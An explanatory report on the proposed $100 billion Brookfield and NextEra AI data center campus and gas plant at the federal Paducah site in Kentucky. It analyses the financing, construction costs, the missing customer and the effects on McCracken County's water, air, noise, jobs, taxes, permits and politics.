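Brookfield is seeking $10 billion from investors for the Brookfield Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Fund, which is at the center of the program. The Next Web's *NextEra and Brookfield plan a $100bn data campus in Kentucky* called it a "$100bn AI-infrastructure fund", but that is ten times the fund's target. The other $90 billion would come from lenders and from co-investors, which put money directly into particular projects alongside the fund. The combined money would buy "up to $100 billion of AI infrastructure assets", according to Brookfield Asset Management's *$100 Billion Investment Program to be Deployed*.

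The split between co-investors and lenders depends on how much the projects can borrow. If debt covered 70% of the $100 billion, the owners would need to contribute $30 billion of equity, with $10 billion coming from the fund and $20 billion from co-investors. If debt covered 80%, co-investors would need to contribute only $10 billion.

The fund launched with $5 billion of commitments from investors including Brookfield itself, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority, according to insideHPC's *Brookfield Partners with NVIDIA on $100B AI Infrastructure Program* (2025). Nvidia committed $2 billion, an amount first made public in an investor document in September 2026, according to a Chinese financial news site (金融界's *英伟达(NVDA.US)再加码AI基建 向Brookfield(BAM.US)全球AI基金投入20亿美元 后者拟募资100亿美元* (2026)). The fund held its first close, when it formally admitted its first group of investors,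 at the end of June 2026, and in September it was still aiming to raise $10 billion.

Even if fully raised, the fund could probably put only a small part of its money into Paducah. Infrastructure funds commonly limit a single investment to about a fifth of their capital, which here would be $2 billion. Rashid said bringing in co-investors and lenders lets Brookfield take on very large projects "without overconcentrating the fund". He also expects more than half of the fund's investments to be in things other than data centers, such as power supplies and computing equipment.

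Brookfield's asset management chief executive, Connor Teskey, told analysts that the firm's AI deals "are not all going in the AI fund" and that some go to its real estate, credit, infrastructure and energy funds. So Brookfield could pay for Paducah partly or wholly from outside the $100 billion program.

### What the project figure buys

A Brookfield spokesperson told the Associated Press that about 30% of the $100 billion, or $30 billion, would pay for building the data center and its power supply. The other $70 billion or so would buy the equipment inside, including servers, routers and chips. The total works out to $56 million per megawatt the campus could draw from the grid, or $83 million per megawatt of computing.

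Most of the equipment would come from factories far from Kentucky. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Fox News that the project would bring "tens of billions of dollars of investment in rural western Kentucky", which is closer to the construction budget than to the full $100 billion.

It is unclear whether the $70 billion includes replacing the chips when they wear out or become outdated. On the Paducah American Energy Hub project page, NextEra labels the $100 billion an estimate "over first 20 years of the project". AI companies typically replace their servers after about five or six years, so a campus that stayed up to date for 20 years would need about four sets of servers. But NextEra attached the same label to the 2032 completion date, where it makes no sense, so the label may just be a general disclaimer.

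Judging by 2025 prices, the $70 billion is probably for one set. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that a gigawatt of AI data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. At that rate, building and equipping a 1.8 GW campus once would cost $90 billion to $108 billion. If the $70 billion covered four sets, each would cost $17.5 billion, or less than $10 billion per gigawatt, far below Huang's figure for Nvidia's products alone.

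The $100 billion could include some money for replacements if Huang's gigawatt referred only to the computing equipment. Nvidia's products for 1.2 GW would then cost about $42 billion, although the campus would need other equipment too. But three full replacements at the original price would bring the 20-year total to $310 billion. The $100 billion is probably closer to the cost of opening the campus than of keeping it competitive for two decades.

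### Is $30 billion enough for construction?

Two other gas plants planned in Kentucky give a good idea of what NextEra's might cost. For one of them, the utility Kentucky Power asked state regulators in November 2026 to approve $2.81 billion, according to The Louisville Focal's *Kentucky Power Seeks Approval for $2.8 Billion Gas Plant* (2026). The plant is for another TeraWulf data center, in the east of the state. Marcellus Drilling News reported that it would be a 760 MW combined-cycle plant, which puts the cost at about $3,700 per kilowatt.

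The second plant is PPL's planned 645 MW unit. Howland (2026), in *PPL utilities disclose 19% cost increase for Kentucky gas-fired power project*, reported that its estimated cost had risen to $1.68 billion, or about $2,600 per kilowatt. PPL's utilities blamed a volatile market and competition for equipment and contractors.

At these prices, 2 GW would cost between $5.2 billion and $7.4 billion. The two estimates may cover different things, which could explain some of the gap. NextEra might pay less because it buys turbines in bulk and would build several units on one site. But it would also compete with PPL and other companies for turbines and workers, and another 19% increase would add $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion.

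The cost of the batteries depends on how much energy they hold. At an assumed installed price of $200 to $300 per kilowatt-hour, four-hour batteries (10.4 GWh) would cost $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion. One-hour batteries would cost much less.

The table also includes the campus buildings, with their cooling and electrical equipment, at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt of computing, which is a common range.

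| Part of the project | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Gas plant, 2 GW | $5.2–7.4 billion |
| Four-hour batteries, 2.6 GW | $2.1–3.1 billion |
| Campus without its computers, 1.2 GW of computing | $12–18 billion |
| Total | $19.3–28.5 billion |

The $30 billion therefore looks reasonable. It would leave between $1.5 billion and $10.7 billion for substations, transmission lines, a gas connection, site preparation and cost overruns. The $1.5 billion could run out quickly, because the developers can't reuse the old plant's switchyards.

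NextEra's part, the gas plant and batteries, would cost about $7 billion to $11 billion before any transmission work. That is a lot even for NextEra, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $8.09 billion. NextEra would need about $530 million to $750 million a year, on top of its fuel and running costs, to earn back the cost of the gas plant alone over 20 years with an 8% return. A contract paying $15 per kilowatt a month would bring in only $360 million a year.

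### How Brookfield would probably raise the money

Developers usually set up a separate company for each large data center. That company signs a long lease with a customer, then borrows against the rent. Lenders can claim the building and the rent if the company fails to pay, but normally little else that the developer owns. The developer and its investors put in the rest of the money as equity, and they keep whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else.

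The lease largely determines how much the company can borrow. Lenders want the rent to exceed the loan payments by a safe margin, often around 30%. Suppose the campus costs $20 billion without its computers, and a customer agrees to pay $2.2 billion a year in rent, after running costs, for 15 years. The company could then afford loan payments of

$2.2 billion ÷ 1.3 = $1.69 billion a year

At 6.5% interest, payments of that size would repay a $15.9 billion loan over 15 years. Brookfield and its co-investors would put in the other $4.1 billion and receive about $0.5 billion a year, a return of about 9%. The table shows what happens if interest rates rise or Brookfield leases only half of the campus.

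| Case | Loan | Equity needed | Equity investors' return over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully leased, 6.5% interest | $15.9 billion | $4.1 billion | About 9% a year |
| Fully leased, 8.5% interest | $14.1 billion | $5.9 billion | About 3% a year |
| Half leased, 6.5% interest | $8.0 billion | $12.0 billion | Investors recover less than a third of their money |

These numbers are illustrative. Brookfield could also sell the campus or lease it again after 15 years, but Teskey said the firm expects to recover its investment and earn a return from the first contract alone. A deal like the one in the first row would meet that standard, while a half-leased campus clearly would not. At 8.5% interest, Brookfield would probably want a higher rent before going ahead.

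In the first case, if Brookfield's customers bought the computers and NextEra paid for the power supply, Brookfield and its co-investors would need only about $4 billion of the $100 billion in cash, and lenders would provide most of the remaining cost of the campus.

NextEra could borrow for the power plant in the same way, against a long-term contract to sell its electricity. In the July release, NextEra listed defaults on "project-specific, limited-recourse financing agreements" among its business risks, so it already uses loans of this kind.

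### Who would own the chips

The partners have not announced who would own the computing equipment, although it accounts for 70% of the cost. There are three likely arrangements. A cloud company could lease a building and fill it with its own servers, as the largest ones usually do. Brookfield could buy the chips and rent out computing power, a business it wants to expand. Or a separate financing company could own the chips and lease them to whoever uses them.

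Brookfield has prepared for that last option. In August 2026 it joined Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and KKR in plans to raise more than $500 billion for Nvidia computing equipment and other AI infrastructure, according to *Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs, KKR to mobilize over $500bn* (Lindholm, 2026). Neither Brookfield nor Nvidia has linked those plans to Paducah.

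The chips' owner would take a bigger risk than the building's owner. A well-maintained building can earn rent for decades, but five-year-old chips may be worth very little, so their cost has to be recovered quickly. Repaying $70 billion over five years at 8% interest would take about $17.5 billion a year. With $2.2 billion in rent and $0.8 billion for electricity, the campus would cost its users about $20 billion a year.

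Very few companies can commit to spending that much at one site, so Brookfield may have to divide the campus among several customers or fill it over several years. Adding customers in stages would reduce everyone's risk, because each party could wait to see whether demand held up. But the campus would also be more likely to stop growing well short of 1.8 GW.

### No announced customer

By early December 2026, neither Brookfield nor NextEra had announced a customer for the campus or a loan to build it. In July, The Next Web listed the main tenants among the unknowns that would determine whether the campus gets built as advertised.

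When an analyst asked in August how Brookfield would protect itself if the industry built too many data centers, Teskey replied, "We don't build on spec," and said the firm builds only after it has secured long-term revenue. If Brookfield keeps to that policy, the campus won't be built without a customer, although the firm could still pay for studies, sign the land lease and perhaps clear the site.

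The Department of Energy expected a data center to take one to two years to build, so Brookfield would need a customer by the end of 2027 at the latest to open the first part by the end of 2028. It would probably need one sooner, because the substations and other electrical equipment can take longer than the building.

The gas plant would probably not go ahead on its own either. At 2026 prices, NextEra could earn about $90 million a year by selling the plant's capacity in MISO's auction. Even with profits from selling electricity, its income would probably fall far short of the $530 million or more the plant would need each year. Other electricity customers would be at risk mainly if Big Rivers had already agreed to pay for the plant.

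Brookfield has relationships with plausible customers. Rashid listed Microsoft and Google among its large partners, and Brookfield has started a company with OpenAI to help businesses adopt AI. But none of those deals commits anyone to Paducah. Brookfield may be negotiating privately with a customer, as developers often do for months before they announce a lease.

### What the companies told investors in the autumn

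NextEra reported its third-quarter results on October 21. It was discussing 30 possible sites, or "hubs", for data centers and other very large customers, and expected to be discussing 40 by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NextEra Energy Q3 2026* (2026). It had signed agreements for three federal hub projects in Texas and Pennsylvania, which did not include Paducah.

Two days later, *NextEra Energy secures $5.7B to support federal energy 'hub' projects* (Penrod, 2026) reported new funding. It seems unlikely that any of the $5.7 billion is for Paducah, given where the signed projects are, even though the Energy Department calls Paducah an American Energy Hub.

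NextEra is also trying to merge with Dominion Energy, a large utility based in Virginia. It expects to complete the deal in the second half of 2027, despite political opposition in the state. The Next Web wrote as if the merger had already happened. NextEra would be finishing a very large merger at about the time it had to commit billions of dollars to Paducah, and it would have dozens of other hubs to choose from.

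Brookfield can raise plenty of money. It raised $25 billion in the third quarter and $123 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to secwatch.observer's *Brookfield Asset Management Q3 FRE $864M (+15%), DE $763M (+15%)* (2026), an automated summary of its filing. Its main infrastructure fund had attracted $26 billion. The AI fund and the firm's infrastructure lending business had together raised $10 billion over the past year, but that figure doesn't show how close the AI fund was to its own $10 billion target.

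The parent company, Brookfield Corporation, reported that the group had $207 billion available to invest. That is many times what Brookfield would need for its share of Paducah, so a shortage of its own money is unlikely to stop the project. The harder part is getting a customer and lenders to commit.

### Borrowing and demand

Lenders would have some reasons to be cautious about Paducah. The partners have not disclosed who would borrow, how much or on what security. Nvidia has invested $2 billion in a Brookfield fund that may finance purchases of Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could be funding some of the demand for its own products, though $2 billion is small beside a $70 billion equipment budget. The most likely customers include large cloud companies that have themselves sold bonds to pay for data centers, and a long lease would protect Brookfield's lenders only as long as the customer could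 pay.

When an analyst asked in August whether credit markets were deep enough to finance everything the industry had proposed, Brookfield's Teskey said they were "incredibly robust" and could "absolutely" support the AI build-out. Brookfield earns fees from raising and investing this money, so he has an interest in sounding confident. Still, Brookfield itself can borrow cheaply. It sold ten-year bonds at 5.298% in the second quarter, although lenders would charge more for a single unfinished data center.

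The companies base their case for demand mainly on scarcity. Rashid said chips, memory and power were all in short supply, and that AI projects in the United States would need 100 GW over the next ten years, but the grid could supply only 30 GW of that. If he is roughly right, AI companies will want sites with their own power supply. He accepted that concerns about overbuilding were "reasonable" and that some investors would waste money, as they had on railroads and fiber-optic cables.

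The wait for its gas plant limits how much Paducah benefits from a shortage of power. A customer that started in 2028 would wait four years for the plant, and could instead choose a site with power available sooner, possibly one of NextEra's other hubs. Paducah would be more attractive to a company planning for the early 2030s, but few AI companies can predict their needs that far ahead.

If lenders became more cautious before a customer signed, Brookfield would probably delay or shrink the campus, and its policy against speculative building would limit the losses. A credit squeeze around 2030 would do more damage. By then Brookfield might have finished some buildings and NextEra might be halfway through a gas plant sized for the full 1.8 GW, while the customers they were counting on for the rest of the campus could no longer borrow to buy chips.

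## Effects on McCracken County: water, air, noise, jobs and taxes

Most of the $100 billion would go to chipmakers and other suppliers outside Kentucky. McCracken County, which has about 68,000 residents, would get jobs and tax revenue, but also several years of heavy construction, a large power plant's exhaust and some noise. The developers have published round numbers for water and jobs but none for local air pollution, noise or taxes.

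### Water

The partners expect the campus and the gas plant together to use less than 5 million gallons of water a day, about a sixth of the 30 million the uranium plant's system could supply. In its *Paducah American Energy Hub Announcement* (2026), the local development agency, Greater Paducah Economic Development, promised "20% less water" than the old 30-million-gallon design figure. That would be 24 million gallons a day, but the same announcement also gives the 5 million figure, so the agency evidently meant less than 20% of the design figure.

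The partners have not specified whether water "use" means withdrawal (the water a plant takes from a river or well) or consumption (the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates). If they mean withdrawal, consumption would be somewhat lower, because cooling towers have to discharge some water to keep minerals from building up.

The campus itself should need little. Its closed-loop cooling would work like a car's radiator: pumps push fluid past the hot chips and then through coils, where fans blow outside air across them. The Paducah American Energy Hub partners would fill the system once and top it up to replace small losses. Removing the campus's heat at full load by evaporation would instead take about 17 million gallons a day. (Some data centers do pass the heat from a closed loop to a second system that evaporates water. Wright's description of the Paducah design seems to rule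 that out.)

The gas plant would therefore probably be the larger user, and its share of the 5 million gallons looks tight. A combined-cycle plant has to cool the steam from its second turbine. With ordinary cooling towers, it typically evaporates about 200 gallons for each megawatt-hour it generates. At full output, a 2 GW plant would evaporate

2,000 MW × 24 hours × 200 gallons = 9.6 million gallons a day

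That is almost twice what the partners expect for the whole project. To stay under 5 million, NextEra could cool some or all of the steam with air, use simple-cycle turbines, which need much less water, or run the plant well below capacity. Air cooling seems the most likely choice because the plant has to serve a data center day and night. But it costs more and reduces output on hot days, when the plant would already have little or no power to spare.

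The Ohio River could easily supply either amount. Greater Paducah Economic Development puts its flow past the site at 130 to 190 billion gallons a day, so 5 million gallons would be at most one gallon in 26,000. The source of the water matters more than the quantity, because heavy pumping from wells could pull polluted groundwater in new directions. Byron Gary of the Kentucky Resources Council told the Associated Press that any withdrawal from the water table under the site would need great care, according to West Kentucky Star. Using the old plant's river intake would avoid that risk, but NextEra has not chosen a source for the gas plant.

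Protect McCracken County, the local residents' group, is worried about pollution instead. It says the work would take place beside a river that supplies drinking water to 5 million people downstream. That figure is close to the usual count for the entire Ohio River, and Paducah is less than 50 miles from the river's end, so most of those people probably live upstream. The concern is still reasonable for the smaller number who live below the site. The risk to them depends on how well the builders control runoff and contaminated soil, which the 5 million gallon estimate doesn't cover.

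### Air pollution

The plant would be the largest gas-fired power station in Kentucky. Gas burns much more cleanly than coal, with very little sulfur dioxide and no ash, but a plant this size would still be a major source of local pollution. The main pollutants would be nitrogen oxides, which form when the flame heats nitrogen in the air and help create smog. Gas turbines also release carbon monoxide, fine particles and small amounts of formaldehyde.

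Nitrogen oxide emissions depend mostly on the equipment. Modern combined-cycle plants usually inject ammonia into the exhaust and pass it over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. This can cut their concentration to about two parts per million. At that level, generating enough electricity for the campus at full load would release roughly 370 tons a year. Without the catalyst, good turbines might manage nine parts per million, or about 1,700 tons a year. A little ammonia escapes from the catalyst and can form fine particles.

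The nearby Shawnee coal plant already emits the same main pollutants. The new plant would add to them unless its power let the Tennessee Valley Authority run Shawnee less. But the campus would probably use nearly all the power NextEra generated, leaving little to replace Shawnee's.

The data center itself could also produce emissions. Most large data centers keep diesel generators for blackouts and test them regularly. Backing up 1.8 GW with 3 MW generators would take 600 of them. Brookfield might need far fewer if the project's batteries could supply some of the backup power, but the partners have not described their backup system.

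The effects in the years before the gas plant opens are also uncertain. When xAI could not get enough grid power for its first data center in Memphis, it brought in dozens of temporary gas turbines, which residents and environmental groups fought. The Paducah partners have not proposed temporary turbines. NextEra Energy promises to add generation "in stages as the campus ramps up", but it has scheduled none before 2032.

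### Noise

Gas turbines, transformers and cooling fans all make a steady noise. The partners say they will model the data center's sound before construction, test it afterwards and monitor it during operation. NextEra plans a similar model for the gas plant. (The fact sheet promises to evaluate lighting through "acoustic modeling" as well, which is presumably a slip.)

In open country, sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A source that measured 60 decibels at 1,000 feet, about as loud as a conversation, would measure 54 at 2,000 feet and 48 at 4,000. But doubling the number of equally loud machines adds 3 decibels, so the finished campus would be louder than a test after the first buildings open would show. Air cooling could add to the noise because it takes many large fans.

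The local development agency argues that the federal land has been zoned for heavy industry for decades. This is fair for the old plant, but much of the land on offer is now a wildlife area. Some members of Protect McCracken County live next to the federal site, and they can't judge the noise from the gas plant until NextEra chooses where to put it.

### The permits

The table lists the main permits the project would probably need, apart from approval of its electricity contract.

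| Permit | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Air construction permit | Kentucky Division for Air Quality | Pollution controls and the effect on local air |
| Air operating permit | Kentucky Division for Air Quality | Emission limits, monitoring and reporting |
| Water withdrawal permit | Kentucky Division of Water | How much water a project takes, and from where |
| Wastewater discharge permit | Kentucky Division of Water | What a project releases into streams or the river |
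| Wetlands permit | US Army Corps of Engineers | Filling protected wetlands or streams |
| Construction certificate | Kentucky's power plant siting board | Location, noise, traffic and effects on neighbors |

The air construction permit is likely to be the hardest to get. A new steam-generating gas plant needs the strictest version of this permit if it could emit more than 100 tons a year of a major pollutant in an area that meets national air standards. NextEra would have to use the best available pollution controls, probably including the catalyst, and show that its emissions, combined with those of other large sources nearby, would not violate the standards. Regulators have up to a year to decide after they receive a complete application. A large gas plant takes about three years to build, so NextEra would probably need to apply by 2028 to open it in 2032.

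The siting board reviews "merchant" plants, which sell power at prices the Public Service Commission doesn't set. NextEra's plant would probably count as one. Applicants must certify that their plants will follow local noise and zoning rules, and residents can ask for a public hearing.

The partners' July fact sheets name no permit applications, which normally follow the kind of studies they were still carrying out.

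### Jobs

The partners estimate that the data center and power facilities will create 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. They have not said whether the 8,000 is the peak number of workers on site or the total over several years. If it is the total, and each person works for one year of a four-year project, the workforce would average 2,000.

The construction budget is large enough to support the more generous reading. If a fifth of the $30 billion went to on-site labor, at $130,000 per worker per year, it would employ about 9,000 people for five years, or about 46,000 worker-years in total.

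The forecast of 600 permanent jobs is in line with those for other very large campuses. When Meta announced its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in 2024, it expected 500 permanent jobs and 5,000 construction workers at the peak. Meta planned more than 2 GW there. Microsoft expected its first data center at the Fairwater site in Wisconsin to employ about 500 people, and about 800 once it opened a second. These are also developers' forecasts, so they don't show that Brookfield will actually hire 600 people.

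Commonwealth Economics (2026) modeled the effects of a hypothetical 400 MW data center in five parts of Kentucky, in a report posted on the website of NetChoice, a technology trade group. The report's job estimates are hard to scale up to Paducah, because the campus would draw 4.5 times as much power but wouldn't need 4.5 times as many technicians or guards.

Six hundred jobs is a small number for a $100 billion project, about one for every $167 million. The uranium plant employed more than 1,000 people when it closed. Still, 600 well-paid jobs would add significantly to the local economy. The partners call the new jobs "high-paying" but have not published a wage. The county's average wage was $58,800, according to figures the local development agency gave the site's citizens advisory board in April (Paducah CAB (2026)).

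Many of the workers would come from elsewhere. According to the same figures, people who live outside the county already fill 20,300 of its jobs, including 2,400 in industries such as manufacturing and construction. A peak of 8,000 builders would be more than three times that 2,400, and the uranium companies would need builders in some of the same years. Some workers could commute from Illinois, Tennessee and Missouri. Others would need somewhere to stay, which would help landlords and hotels but could raise rents for residents.

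### Taxes

Greater Paducah Economic Development compares the $100 billion with the assessed value of the county's existing property, about $7 billion. Craig Clymer, who heads the county government as judge-executive, expects the project and the uranium companies to let the county "continue to reduce taxes while also increasing services". The county's actual gain could be large, but it depends on any tax breaks the developers might seek and on how quickly the equipment loses value.

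A private project on federal land is subject to local property tax, even though the land itself is exempt. Kentucky generally taxes a company's lease of exempt property if the company uses the property to make a profit, unless the property is federal and someone makes equivalent payments instead. Buildings and equipment that a private company owns are also taxable, as is a gas plant on private land.

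A property tax rate of 10 cents per $100 would raise $10 million a year for each $10 billion of taxable property. The county, the schools and other local bodies each set their own rates. But most of the project's value would be in computers. If $70 billion of equipment lost a fifth of its original value each year and the owners didn't replace it, it would be worth $14 billion after four years.

The schools would not keep all of the extra money. Kentucky's school funding formula reduces each district's state aid by 30 cents per $100 of assessed property, the amount the district is expected to raise itself. Another $10 billion of property could therefore reduce state aid to the county's schools by up to $30 million a year, though never by more than the aid they receive.

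The county could also give up much of the property tax. Under an industrial revenue bond deal, a common incentive in Kentucky, a local government takes legal title to a company's property and leases it back. This exempts most of the property from the tax, and the company makes negotiated payments. The Paducah American Energy Hub partners promise "new tax revenue which can benefit local communities" and donations to local organizations, but their fact sheet includes no amounts or agreement with the county.

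The largest tax break would come from the state. Kentucky's data center incentive program began with House Bill 8 of 2024, according to *Data Centers in Kentucky* (2026), a report by EPIC, the state's energy planning commission. The program exempts qualifying data centers' equipment from the 6% sales tax. Lawmakers first limited it to the state's largest county, then opened it to the others in 2025. On $70 billion of equipment, the exemption would be worth $4.2 billion. The state would otherwise collect that money, because Kentucky counties have no general sales tax.

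The development agency also expects revenue from sales tax on the campus's electricity. If the campus spent $800 million a year on power, a 6% tax would bring the state $48 million. The agency mentions the schools, so it may mean a separate tax of up to 3% that Kentucky school districts can charge on utility bills. That tax could raise up to $24 million a year locally and, unlike property tax on computers, would not shrink as the equipment aged.

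Payroll taxes would bring in less. Kentucky counties can tax wages that people earn within their borders, wherever those people live. At a 1% tax rate, 600 employees earning $80,000 each would pay $480,000 a year. The 8,000 construction workers would pay $6.4 million a year at the same wage, but only until construction ended.

### What the county can control

The county can't veto the lease, and the Energy Department doesn't need county zoning approval to use its own land. A private tenant has less protection from state and local rules than the department does. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock*, a 1987 case about a mine in a national forest, the Supreme Court held that a state could impose environmental rules on a company working on federal land. The Court did not decide whether the state could also control how the company used that land.

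State pollution permits would therefore apply to the campus, and the partners have promised to follow local noise ordinances. County zoning is less certain to apply. Several other Kentucky counties have passed moratoriums on data centers, according to the Kentucky Association of Counties' *Beshear issues executive order establishing framework for data centers*. If McCracken County passed one, Brookfield and the department could argue that it didn't apply to federal land.

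The county would have more influence over the power facilities, because some of them would probably stand on private land, where ordinary zoning applies. The county could also bargain over an industrial revenue bond, since it doesn't have to agree to one. Its position would be stronger before Brookfield and NextEra had their other approvals.

### Frankfort's argument over the rules

On August 6, eight days after the announcement, Governor Andy Beshear described an executive order on data centers (Niemeyer, 2026, *Beshear issues executive order to protect against 'harmful impacts' of data centers*). He had complained in July that he had not been kept informed. The order directs state officials to deny permits to any data center that would harm air quality, water supplies, protected wetlands or other natural resources. Developers must also submit a plan for protecting other customers from higher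 electricity bills and commit to paying their "full and fair share" of state and local taxes.

A literal reading of the order could cause serious problems for Paducah, because any 2 GW gas plant makes the air somewhat worse. But NextEra would own the gas plant separately from the data center, so the order may not cover the plant. It is also unclear whether a developer would be paying its full share if it claimed the sales tax exemption, which an executive order can't repeal.

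Critics have questioned whether Beshear can tell the Public Service Commission how to rule on rates. He called the order "fully enforceable" in WKYT's *Beshear defends executive order on data centers* (2026) and told doubters to watch what happened. At least one developer, TeraWulf, complied by submitting an energy plan for its Hancock County project within about a week, according to WEKU's *Developer says KY data center with Anthropic ties meets new limits* (2026). The order may not last long enough to govern all of Paducah's permits, because Beshear's term ends in December 2027 and his successor could withdraw it.

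Robert Stivers, the Republican president of the state Senate, supports data centers and agrees with Beshear that developers should pay for the infrastructure they need. In a column the day before the Paducah announcement, he called questions about bills, water and noise "legitimate" but argued that the state could protect communities and still gain jobs. But he called the order "political theater" and wants the legislature to write the rules.

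Earlier in the year, the Kentucky House passed House Bill 593, which would have barred utilities from making other customers subsidize data centers, but the bill died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Republican Representative Josh Bray, plans to file another bill in the first week of the 2027 session. If that bill passes, it could apply to Paducah before the Public Service Commission rules on the campus's electricity contract.

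Beshear also said that local jurisdictions should decide whether to welcome a data center. By then, the federal government had already chosen the developers for the Paducah site.

### The demand for one study

Protect McCracken County first focused on the two uranium projects. Its co-founder Erica Moore launched a petition on Memorial Day 2026 to halt work on both until an independent study of their combined environmental effects was complete. Two days later, the petition had more than 250 signatures toward a goal of 5,000, according to WKMS's *New McCracken County group calling for transparency on local nuclear developments* (2026). By July, the group wanted the study to include the data center.

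Moore told Niemeyer that the group doesn't oppose development in general, but its biggest concern is that all of these projects would be at a Superfund site. She called the request "very reasonable". In May she had suggested to county officials that the two uranium companies share the cost with any AI company that came. That would partly answer Paducah Mayor George Bray's question about who would pay, but the county would need to choose the firm itself for residents to trust the result.

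A combined study would fill some gaps. The air permit would account for other large sources nearby, but no single permit would cover the projects' combined effects on traffic, housing, water and contaminated soil. The draft federal study of Global Laser Enrichment's plant didn't cover General Matter's project. Bray is probably right that the county can't force the department to wait for a study. But the county could commission its own smaller study, because consultants don't need federal permission to examine roads, housing, river water or air outside the fence. They would need the department's cooperation to test soil on its land.

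The Kentucky Resources Council's main concern here is that the department might bypass normal permitting. That would be difficult for the gas plant, which needs state permits. The risk is greater for early work on the federal land, such as clearing trees, because the department does the environmental review itself.

### Meetings and the November election

The partners promised "multiple opportunities, including public meetings" for residents to ask questions, but gave no dates in their July fact sheets. In June, before the announcement, the city and county held two educational meetings about nuclear energy, which drew about 150 and 50 people (Operle, 2026, *Seeking nuclear-ready community designation, Paducah, McCracken County host educational meetings*).

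State Representative Adam Moore, a Lexington Democrat, held a listening session on data centers in Frankfort, the state capital, on October 1, according to West Kentucky Star's *Kentuckians can weigh in on data centers Thursday in Frankfort*. Residents spoke out there about data centers across the state (James (2026), in *Data center discussions heat up in Frankfort, Lexington*). Paducah residents could attend, but Frankfort is more than 200 miles away.

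Hundreds of people came to NextEra's open house in Brownsville, Pennsylvania, in September to ask about a similar project, a 3.75 GW power plant, according to Herald-Standard's *NextEra holds open house for $13B Fayette County power plant proposal* (2026). In Ohio, SB Energy held an open house on the huge gas plant it plans for a data center near the Portsmouth uranium site. The event covered only the power plant, though residents also asked about the data center, according to Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country’s Largest Gas Power Plant*. Paducah residents could be similarly frustrated if Brookfield and NextEra hold separate meetings.

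The November 3 election for county judge-executive gave voters little chance to judge the data center plan. Clymer, the Republican incumbent, and Mayor Bray, who ran as an independent, both supported the project. Bray called it a "generational opportunity", and Clymer had answered a petition against Kentucky data centers with "I'm fully supportive of AI", according to his Change.org page, *Craig Clymer*. Danielle Guminski, a nurse practitioner, joined the race over the summer as a write-in and was the third candidate (Operle (2026), in *2026 McCracken County Judge-Executive general election*).

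Clymer won with 12,677 votes to Bray's 7,558, according to West Kentucky Star's *Clymer re-elected as McCracken Judge-executive over Bray*. All three county commissioners ran unopposed. In another Kentucky county that May, a magistrate who had led the push for a data center moratorium won his Republican primary with 82% of the vote, according to WKMS's *The fight over data centers was front and center* (2026). He thought voters there were angry about officials' secrecy. McCracken County's officials have promised to be open about the Paducah project. But what the county gets from it will largely depend on the lease, the electricity contract and any tax deal, and the parties may negotiate much of that in private.
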